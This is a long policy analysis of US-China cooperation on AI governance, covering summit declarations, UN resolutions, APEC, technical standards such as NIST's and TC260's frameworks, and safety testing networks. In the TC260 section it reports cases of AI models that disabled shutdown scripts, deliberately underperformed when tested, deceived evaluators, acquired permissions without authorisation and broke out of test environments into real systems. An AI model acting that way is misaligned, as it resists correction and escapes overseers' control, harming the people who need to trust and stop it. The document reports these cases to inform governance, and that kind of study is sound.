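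The signatories also said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including through testing. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes this as calling on developers to submit their models for safety testing, which is a little stronger than the declaration's wording. The declaration does not specify who should do the testing, so a company could satisfy it by testing its own models.

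Britain had invited China over the objections of some of its own politicians, but it left China off its list of "like-minded" participants in the second day's ministerial meeting, and the Chinese delegate did not appear in the group photograph. China's science ministry said afterwards that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had been in the room, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Britain declined to explain.

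### Seoul without China

The second summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after the US-China talks in Geneva. It produced three documents, all of which appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). All three name the United States but not China.

China did not sign the Seoul Declaration or the Statement of Intent on safety science because only leaders endorsed them, and according to CSIS, the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' session. The leaders came from ten countries, mostly American allies, and the European Union. Beijing would probably not have signed the declaration anyway, because it includes a promise to protect "democratic values".

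China's absence from the Ministerial Statement is more puzzling, because the 27 countries that endorsed it included India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Beijing does not seem to have given a public reason. The ministers went further than the Bletchley text by recognising a growing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. This is speculation, but China may not have wanted outsiders to examine its companies' models, and it may also have had little say in the draft.

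The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help a non-state actor make a biological weapon, and one that could deceive its overseers or copy itself without permission. Yuyuan Tantian put much the same question first on its list for the new dialogue in October 2026. If China had joined the statement in 2024, the two sides might have had two years' work to build on.

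### Paris without the United States

China and the United States reversed their earlier positions at the Paris summit in February 2025. China endorsed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch Observatory, 2025), but the United States and Britain did not.

France and its co-host India had shifted the summit's focus to access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. In the statement's one short paragraph on trust and safety, the participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

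In *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, Hallam (2025) drew the American reasons for declining from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance said that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and that American AI must stay free from ideological bias. He also warned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, apparently meaning China.

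The complaint about regulation does not fit the statement very well, because the statement contains no rules. Vance was mostly attacking European laws. The Trump administration probably disliked other parts of the text more, such as its passages on sustainability and gender equality and its support for new UN bodies on AI. Britain's spokesman complained instead that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided some of the harder questions about national security.

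China gave up nothing by signing. It gained a contrast with Washington, and the statement supported the UN bodies that it wanted.

### How both could sign in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026 the White House's Michael Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) noted that the leaders' statement had not yet been released. It came out late the next day, and Fortune (2026) reported that both the United States and China had endorsed it.

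The declaration's wording explains how this was possible. In the version that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, 90 countries and two international organisations "take note" of a series of projects, such as a shared collection of AI tools and a guide to training workers. Nearly every project is explicitly voluntary. On security, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration.

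The United States and China agreed in 2026 to a text that left out the dangers they had promised to study in 2023. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos less than seven weeks later.

### Two UN resolutions in 2024

The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China led another just over three months later. Each country supported the other's resolution.

The American text was *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a UN General Assembly resolution. When it was submitted on 11 March, it had 55 sponsors, including the United States but not China. When the Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days later, it had more than 120, including China. The draft encouraged governments to promote testing for risks before AI systems are deployed, and to let users and outsiders report flaws and incidents. It also dealt at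 length with helping developing countries, which probably made it easier for China to support.

*Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a UN General Assembly resolution proposed by China, is almost entirely about capacity-building, which means giving countries the infrastructure, skills and money to make or use AI. Governments adopted it on 1 July, asking richer countries to offer training, joint research and technology transfer. They also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.

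The same day, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used that phrase to criticize a recent US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. He said such measures did not create an inclusive environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also thanked the United States for its positive role in the negotiations.

Washington could support the Chinese resolution without changing its export controls, because the resolution calls for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms". Under that wording, an American company does not have to sell a chip to a Chinese customer if it does not want to or is not allowed to. The American resolution has the same phrase, and both resolutions leave out military AI.

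The mutual support still had value because it showed that diplomats from the two countries could negotiate a text on AI during the same months that their colleagues in Geneva failed to address each other's points. ABC News saw it as cooperation on important first steps. But the diplomats succeeded by leaving each government free to continue as before. A joint American and Chinese project to carry out one of the resolutions would have been a stronger sign of cooperation. Instead, China co-hosted a follow-up meeting with Zambia, shown in UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*.

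### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who each year summarise research on the technology's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss AI policy.

The United States let the resolution pass without demanding a vote. On the same day, it did demand a vote on an unrelated text about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later, Washington demanded a vote on the names of the panel's members. Its representative called both bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according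 to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). It is not clear why Washington waited until then.

The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, WTOP (2026) reported. China's representative urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" in its work.

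Even so, an American official took part when the Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 170 countries sent representatives, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the American participation as working-level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

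China sent its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, who spoke in a session on the gap between rich and poor countries. He called for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This was an answer to Washington's campaign to get other countries to buy American AI, though Jia did not mention the United States.

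The panel presented its first report at the meeting. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. The panel's chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

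Some experts who discussed the Geneva meeting at Brookings later that month thought it had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found the Geneva discussion too abstract. The dialogue's next session will be in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that.

### APEC in 2025 and 2026

The United States and China also both belong to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies that works by consensus, so neither can be outvoted. In November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, APEC's leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030, after Trump had left the country. The initiative is voluntary and encourages innovation, training and investment in AI infrastructure.

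China hosted APEC in 2026 and kept the focus on development. Tanner and colleagues write that China planned for digital ministers to issue a joint statement in July and for a forum run by the Cyberspace Administration to issue an "action initiative" on AI development. Other sessions covered AI literacy, data and industry.

At the leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "globalist regulation", but he apparently did not mean every rule on AI. In the same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. His officials have explained the objection in more detail than he has.

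### The American objection

Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that AI governance has to be local because people in different countries have different needs. In his view, the bureaucracy of international bodies would slow the spread of AI, and a focus on "speculative risks" would protect established companies and hold back developing countries. He also warned that governments could use central control introduced for the sake of safety to impose tyranny.

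The Trump administration also worried that China would influence the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes that passage and reports a more flexible comment from Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official. Helberg said in June 2026 that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies", but was still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes.

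This position leaves room for the SI Dialogue, where Washington can discuss a few specific dangers with Beijing without giving any third country a vote. It is less convincing as an objection to the existing UN bodies. The UN panel will not recommend policies, so it is unlikely to regulate American companies. Washington may fear what the panel could become, but it would have more influence over that if it took part.

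The United States is also willing to organise other countries when it can choose them. At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, it got 34 other countries to join it in a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica is an American-led group on supply chains for chips and minerals.

### The Chinese case and China's own organisation

China's case for the UN is mainly about who makes decisions on AI. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026), Sun, who works at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, called the UN the most universal and representative international organisation and said all countries should take part in decisions as equals. He warned that a few countries and companies could otherwise monopolise AI.

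The argument is a good one, whatever China's motives. Australia is not part of the SI Dialogue, yet an OpenAI agent got into one of its government's systems. Like Australia, most countries will have to live with models that Americans and Chinese build, and have no say in how either group tests them.

The arrangement would also suit China. It can usually count on support from many developing countries at the UN, whereas Britain and South Korea kept it out of their leaders' meetings. If the UN told countries to share computing power, the United States would have the most to share. But China has not always welcomed UN demands on itself. For example, it abstained in the vote on AI in nuclear command.

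Beijing also puts capacity-building ahead of safety at the UN. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. China therefore shares this priority with many governments. A programme to train engineers in Zambia may be useful, but it would not help anyone contain an AI agent that had escaped human control.

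Xi announced China's main proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It addressed safety by calling for risk-based testing and assessment, and it called for UN talks about an international body to govern AI. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and attempts to block other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American export controls. *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, said that China's UN resolution embodied the initiative's core principles.

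Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it in South Korea that autumn. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships there with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South. The two figures may describe the same agreement, with the second excluding China. China's economic planning agency also issued an action plan at the conference for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open technology and security.

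China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, and its reasons for also wanting an organisation in Shanghai are not obvious. Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it could in principle carry out projects while the UN discusses rules. Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Which view proves right will depend largely on whether the organisation starts to write its own rules or standards. China brought the organisation's member countries together, much as the United States did with Pax Silica.

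### Following a promise home

One can try to judge whether the declarations had any effect by checking whether their promises led to rules, budgets or institutions.

At Bletchley, governments said they would develop "relevant public sector capability". The best American candidate for a result of that declaration is the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, but the United States announced it at the summit on the day the declaration came out, so the declaration cannot have led to it. Two days earlier, Biden had signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department much of the work the institute took on. The summit may have sped up the announcement, and Britain's plans for its own institute probably helped.

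There is weaker evidence that the American resolution of March 2024 influenced later policy. It encouraged testing before deployment, and Trump's order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to some models up to 30 days before release. But Mythos is a much more likely reason for that order than a UN resolution from the Biden years, and Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing.

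TC260 wrote the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 expressly to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. This is the clearest example in China of domestic follow-up to a declaration, but the United States never endorsed the initiative, so the framework is not evidence that the two countries influenced each other.

CnAISDA is more plausibly an effect of the summits themselves. Chinese institutions unveiled it around the time of the Paris summit, after the United States, Britain and several other countries had set up safety institutes. China needed someone to send to meetings with those institutes, and it probably would not have created the network in that form without them. But Beijing was responding to other governments' institutes, and little evidence connects CnAISDA to a particular promise in the Bletchley text.

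The most direct result of the Bletchley summit was an international group of experts to report on the science of advanced AI, which belongs to neither the US nor China. The group published its interim report in time for the Seoul summit. Participants in the Brookings discussion in July 2026 thought that the group's reports and the UN panel's had helped different forums settle on a similar list of risks.

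## Technical standards and risk management frameworks

A list of risks is of little use to an AI company until someone turns it into procedures. The United States and China do some of this work together in an international committee on AI standards, but the committee's main standards contain little about frontier models. Each country's own frameworks cover these models in more detail and have come to list many of the same dangers, although American and Chinese officials did not write them together.

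### How countries make an AI standard together

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards in many fields. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. A joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has handled AI standards since 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. Its first chair, Wael William Diab, was then a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei.

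Chinese engineers who want a standard for testing whether an AI agent can get out of a sealed test environment must first convince the Standardization Administration of China to send the committee a proposal. The member countries then vote on whether to start, and at least five must promise experts. Those experts join a working group and write the drafts. Many work for companies, but they are supposed to give their own technical judgment rather than a national position.

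National bodies then comment on a committee draft, and the working group has to address the comments. After that, each country casts one formal vote on a nearly final text. The text passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. After any last corrections, and sometimes one more vote, ISO and IEC publish the standard.

Developing an international standard often takes about three years, much longer than an AI model stays at the frontier. Neither the United States nor China has a veto, so Chinese engineers could get a standard adopted over American objections if enough other countries supported it.

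Export controls have already disrupted international standards work once. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Some American companies then held back in standards meetings, because explaining a technical proposal to a Huawei engineer might have counted as an export. Commerce issued an exemption for standards work in June 2020 and widened it in 2022. The US government had evidently concluded that American companies would lose influence if they stayed silent, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

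### What the international standards ask for

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to handle them and consider the effects on people outside the organisation. It must also name who is responsible, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. Anthropic, for example, obtained certification in January 2025.

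ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks, and organisations cannot be certified against it. It adapts ISO's general risk management standard to AI, with advice on how to identify a risk, estimate its likelihood and consequences, decide whether it is acceptable, and treat it if it isn't.

Both standards leave the hardest decisions about a frontier model to its developer. The 42001 standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so if two certified laboratories found that their new models gave the same help to someone making a virus, one could cancel its release and the other could go ahead. Neither standard prescribes a test for dangerous biological knowledge, or for whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says such gaps exist partly because most AI risk standards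 were designed for systems that do one kind of task. It adds that frontier developers' newer safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management.

China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended national standard in November 2024, without changing its content. Colorado's 2024 AI law named it, along with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, as a model for companies' risk management programmes. Companies in both countries can therefore organise their work from the same text. This is probably the closest thing the two countries have to a common standard on AI risk, but it deals with how a company is run and only indirectly with what its models can do.

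### The American framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Organisations "govern" by assigning responsibility and setting policies, and "map" by working out where a system will be used and whom it could harm. They then "measure" the risks they have found and "manage" them, which can mean deciding not to release the system.

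NIST's original framework describes the qualities of trustworthy AI, such as safety, security and fairness, but gives little detail on particular dangers. NIST filled some of that gap in July 2024 with a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The profile suggests more than 200 actions and lists 12 risks, including cyberattacks, invented facts, environmental damage, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model escaping its operators' control is not one of the 12, though some of the suggested actions would help with it.

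NIST addressed frontier models more directly in a separate guide on preventing their misuse, which it issued in draft in July 2024 and January 2025. In it, NIST recommends that developers estimate a model's danger before building it, protect it from theft, and release it only once they have the risks under control.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Removing misinformation takes the American framework further from the Chinese one, in which control of information is a central concern, but does not affect the passages on weapons. NIST has meanwhile been working on narrower documents. It published a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025, and CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026.

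### Three Chinese versions in three years

TC260 has revised its framework every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration guides the work, and research institutes, universities and companies help write the framework. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), contributors to the second version included Alibaba and Huawei.

Version 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased training data, and those that arise when people use it. It already went beyond ordinary product safety by considering that AI could become autonomous and try to seize control from humans, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted.

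Version 2.0 added a category for wider social effects, such as job losses. It also introduced a way of grading risks, warned that criminals could build "malicious models" from open ones, and discussed weapons in more detail. According to Sheehan and Singer, its only proposed remedy for the dangers of open models was to assess more carefully how their flaws spread. They rightly found this unsatisfying, since most leading Chinese models are open.

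TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) focuses on AI agents and has a separate appendix on managing them. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares the approach to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when retiring it.

The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps to make itself more capable, and asks whether humans will lose control of the speed and direction of progress. The main text says models may acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box describes a model that disabled the script meant to shut it down, others that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested, and some that broke out of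 a test environment and into real systems. The box does not name the models or their developers.

Version 3.0 also calls for AI to remain "always under human control". Xi used nearly the same phrase with Trump in September and November, apparently repeating language already established in China.

Some of the risks listed in the framework are criticisms of the United States. Under supply chains, TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to cut off chips, software and services. It also criticises closed models, the kind that leading American companies sell, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards. It acknowledges, however, that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

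The published aims of the SI Dialogue leave out chips, but the Chinese framework lists chip controls. If American and Chinese officials compared the two frameworks line by line, they could bring chips back into the discussion, even if the exercise looked purely technical.

| | NIST framework and generative AI profile | TC260 framework, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2023 and July 2024 | September 2026 |
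| How it sorts risks | 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens | Risks inside the technology, in its use, and to society |
| How it ranks them | Each organisation sets its own tiers and tolerance | By use, level of intelligence and scale |
| What it asks of developers | Govern, map, measure and manage | Apply technical and management measures that match the grade of risk |
| Models that deceive testers | Not among the 12 risks | Named, with examples |
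| Export controls | Not a risk | A supply chain risk |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Guidance |

### How guidance becomes a duty

Neither framework is law. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 of China's framework is not mandatory, but regulators may follow it when they oversee companies. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry described the framework's contents as recommendations. A Chinese laboratory that ignores the passage on recursive self-improvement therefore breaks no rule, unless another law covers what it did.

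China's binding rules are chiefly in the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China are responsible for the legality of their training data and their models' output, and many must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The Indian Express reports that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that the rules do not provide for outside evaluators to work inside laboratories on a continuing basis.

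TC260's basic security requirements for generative AI, issued in early 2024, listed 31 risks. Companies had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering these risks, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The document was formally only technical guidance, but companies used it to prepare for their security assessments, and it later became the basis of a national standard. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. The list does not mention biological weapons, so a model could do well on the test and still be good at helping someone make them.

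The framework can become binding in a similar way. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to implement the framework. Rules on labelling AI-generated content, backed by a mandatory standard, took effect in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States.

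AI agents seem to be the next subject for standards. TC260 issued a guide to deploying agents securely in July 2026, and in September it opened a consultation on a guide for agent developers. Both are only practice guides, but The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world.

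In the United States, states have done more than Congress to give NIST's work legal weight. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company can defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they take national and international standards into account. They must also give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. By contrast, China's Interim Measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. If a Chinese company built a model like Claude Mythos and kept it private, as Anthropic did, much of the Chinese system would not apply.

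### A question about a virus

A laboratory about to train a new model might worry that the model could help someone make a virus spread more easily. To manage that risk, it might follow NIST's profile if it is in San Francisco, or TC260's framework if it is in Shanghai. The details of the Chinese approach to this risk come mostly from Sheehan and Singer's account of version 2.0 of the framework.

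| Stage | San Francisco, following NIST | Shanghai, following TC260 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk | Easier access to information or design abilities for such weapons | Loss of control over knowledge of such weapons, which terrorists might acquire |
| Before training | Write a test plan and decide how to respond to bad results | Grade the risk by use, intelligence and scale |
| Training data | Check it for information about such weapons | Exclude sensitive data in high-risk fields |
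| Testing | Attack the model and compare the results with thresholds set beforehand | Assess the model internally, with outside checks and spot checks by regulators |
| Release | Make a "go" or "no-go" decision, with a plan for halting | Apply safeguards that match the grade |
| Afterwards | Monitor use and record incidents | Find, trace and deal with problems under an emergency plan |

The two laboratories would do many of the same things. The entry on Chinese testing is based on a description by Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another official admitted in the same report that some routine professional testing, including tests of models' safeguards, was still missing.

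NIST and TC260 differ on training data. NIST's profile recommends that developers find out what is in their data but lets them decide what to remove, while TC260's framework calls for removing dangerous material. TC260's rule appears safer, but it could make models worse at legitimate vaccine research. It also may not work for long, because some models retrieve documents while answering, a risk noted in version 2.0 of the framework. Such a model could look up a paper on viruses that its developer had kept out of training.

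The Chinese grading method also suits this danger rather poorly, because it treats scale as a factor and one user is enough to start an epidemic. Scale is a more sensible factor for a chatbot that spreads false rumours, since more users mean more harm. If the Shanghai laboratory gave its model to only 50 biologists, scale would count towards a lower grade, although any of them might misuse it. The model's level of intelligence could still raise the grade, depending on how the laboratory weighs the factors.

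The weakness of NIST's profile is that it calls for a risk threshold without giving a number, so each AI laboratory sets its own. A laboratory could decide that a model is too dangerous only if it guides a complete beginner through every step of making a biological weapon, and then approve a model that greatly helps a biology student do the same.

The two laboratories would benefit most from comparing the details of the testing under their frameworks. They could check whether they ask similar questions, whether their testers try equally hard to get past refusals, and what score would make each laboratory stop.

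### Where the resemblance comes from

Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. This agreement is convergence rather than cooperation, which would require the two sides to have worked on something together, or at least to have adjusted their own work because of the other.

American and Chinese experts have done some joint work on standards, mainly in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. In April 2024 the Geneva-based World Digital Technology Academy also published a method for testing the security of large language models. Staff at the Chinese company Ant Group drafted it, and people from several companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, reviewed it. Scholars have also worked on shared definitions. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and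 colleagues, 2026) counts three reports on AI terminology from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. None of this shows that American and Chinese officials planned the overlap between their frameworks.

Borrowing from American sources explains more of version 3.0. TC260 attributes the cases in its box to industry reports, and at least two of them closely match well-known American cases. One matches a 2025 report by the American group Palisade Research that an OpenAI model had altered a script to avoid being shut down. Another, in which models broke out of a test and attacked real systems, fits the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before TC260 published version 3.0. Chinese officials seem to have read what American researchers and companies disclosed about their own failures and taken it seriously.

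Some of the overlap would probably have happened anyway. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that TC260 attributed version 2.0 partly to technical breakthroughs "beyond expectation", such as strong reasoning models. Chinese companies now sell agents that can run programs and spend money, so Chinese regulators have to worry about agents that do so without permission. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a 90-page TC260 report on agents. The report deals mainly with ordinary failures, such as data leaks and misused tools, which Chinese engineers would not need American help to discover.

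The route matters for what the two governments do next. If TC260 learns from American disclosures, American companies already influence Chinese safety guidance whenever they publish an embarrassing incident, and they would lose some of that influence by publishing less. Chinese influence on American guidance would be harder to show, because the main NIST documents on these risks are older than version 3.0 and cannot have drawn on it.

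An official table matching the two frameworks would be better evidence of cooperation. NIST calls such tables crosswalks and has published them for several other texts, including a Singaporean testing framework and Japanese guidelines for business. It also offers one for ISO/IEC 42001, which China has adopted as a national standard. An engineer can therefore already match NIST's framework to a Chinese standard, though that standard covers management systems and is separate from TC260's work on dangerous models. The two governments' public accounts of the SI Dialogue do not mention a crosswalk between the NIST and TC260 frameworks.

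### Who gains from a standard

Companies compete to shape technical standards because the winner may not have to change its products. If an international standard matches what a Chinese camera maker already does, foreign rivals have to redesign their products and may also have to pay for the Chinese company's patents. The Trump administration's complaint about Chinese influence on facial recognition standards reflects this worry, as well as a fear that surveillance will spread.

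China has a similar worry about American rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would welcome exchanging methods for evaluating models, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to aisafetychina. At a seminar in Beijing in July 2026, Pan Jianfeng of the Chinese security company 360 called for a single international system of AI benchmarks with mutual recognition, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global*.

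Under mutual recognition, the United States and China would accept each other's test results. This would save companies money, but it would be difficult because the two governments do not trust each other's testers. The United States has had Pan's company on its export blacklist since 2020, and CAISI has tested Chinese models without waiting for China to certify them.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that developing more precise shared practices with China is in America's interest, since a cyberattack that stopped Chinese factories would hurt the world economy. Supporters of shared methods add that a good test gives neither side an advantage. If both countries agree on how to measure whether an agent can leave a sealed environment, each can run the test on its own models and keep the results private.

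China and the United States would probably find it easier to agree on how to measure a model's safety than on which models pass. If a standard required a model's safeguards to survive a skilled user's attempt to remove them, most open models would fail, and most of the leading open models are Chinese. If it required independent experts to examine the model's parameters, American companies would object, because they keep those parameters secret. Both rules can be reasonably defended on safety grounds. The two countries would do better to agree first on how to run the tests and to publish the pass marks separately, so that a dispute over the pass marks does not delay agreement on the tests.

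## Model testing and company safety commitments

Governments already test frontier models, but American and Chinese testers do not test them together. Companies in the two countries have promised, mostly in separate documents, to test their own models and manage the risks. Most of the American companies that promised to publish a safety framework did so, but several later weakened theirs. None of the Chinese companies that made the same promise appears to have published one.

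### A testing network without China

On 21 November 2024, AI safety institutes and similar offices launched a network in San Francisco. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists its members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Commission. The network built on the statement of intent from the Seoul leaders' session, to which China had not been invited.

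The members test the same models and compare results. In the first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers used Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn how small differences in the test setup affected the scores. Later exercises covered ten languages and then AI agents. One of the languages was Mandarin, although no institute from mainland China took part.

Any US-China exchange on testing would need agreement on test conditions, because two laboratories can ask a model identical questions and still get different scores if one gives it more time or better tools.

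In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reports that the membership stayed the same. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, the network has since met in Seoul to continue work on evaluation methods and has a public best-practice document. Chinese testers can therefore use the network's methods but have no vote on them.

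China has had a body that could join since CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, but neither side seems to have explained publicly why it hasn't joined. The narrower focus on measurement should in principle make it easier to include Chinese testers. But most members are American allies, and some would be reluctant to discuss cyber tests with Chinese representatives present.

### Why CAISI and CnAISDA do not match

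Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Chinese institutions presented CnAISDA in Paris as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. But CnAISDA depends on its members' testers, whereas CAISI has its own. If Bessent wanted to compare a test with the Chinese, CAISI could send the people who ran it, while CnAISDA would have to find a member willing to send its testers.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether CnAISDA signals a serious national commitment or is "mostly talk". CnAISDA's lack of testers doesn't settle the question, because other Chinese institutions have them. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations and at least three government-backed institutions that had published tests for frontier risks.

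One of the most active testers is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. Its tests have found serious risks, but most of the published results omit the models' names, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also prevents American testers from rerunning the tests on the same models and customers from avoiding unsafe ones.

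Chinese authorities have since begun building a safety benchmark for large models. The risks it addresses include data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Both risks matter to hospitals, but they overlap only a little with CAISI's work on cyberattacks and biology.

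### What CAISI found in Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The first evaluation, published that September and described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.
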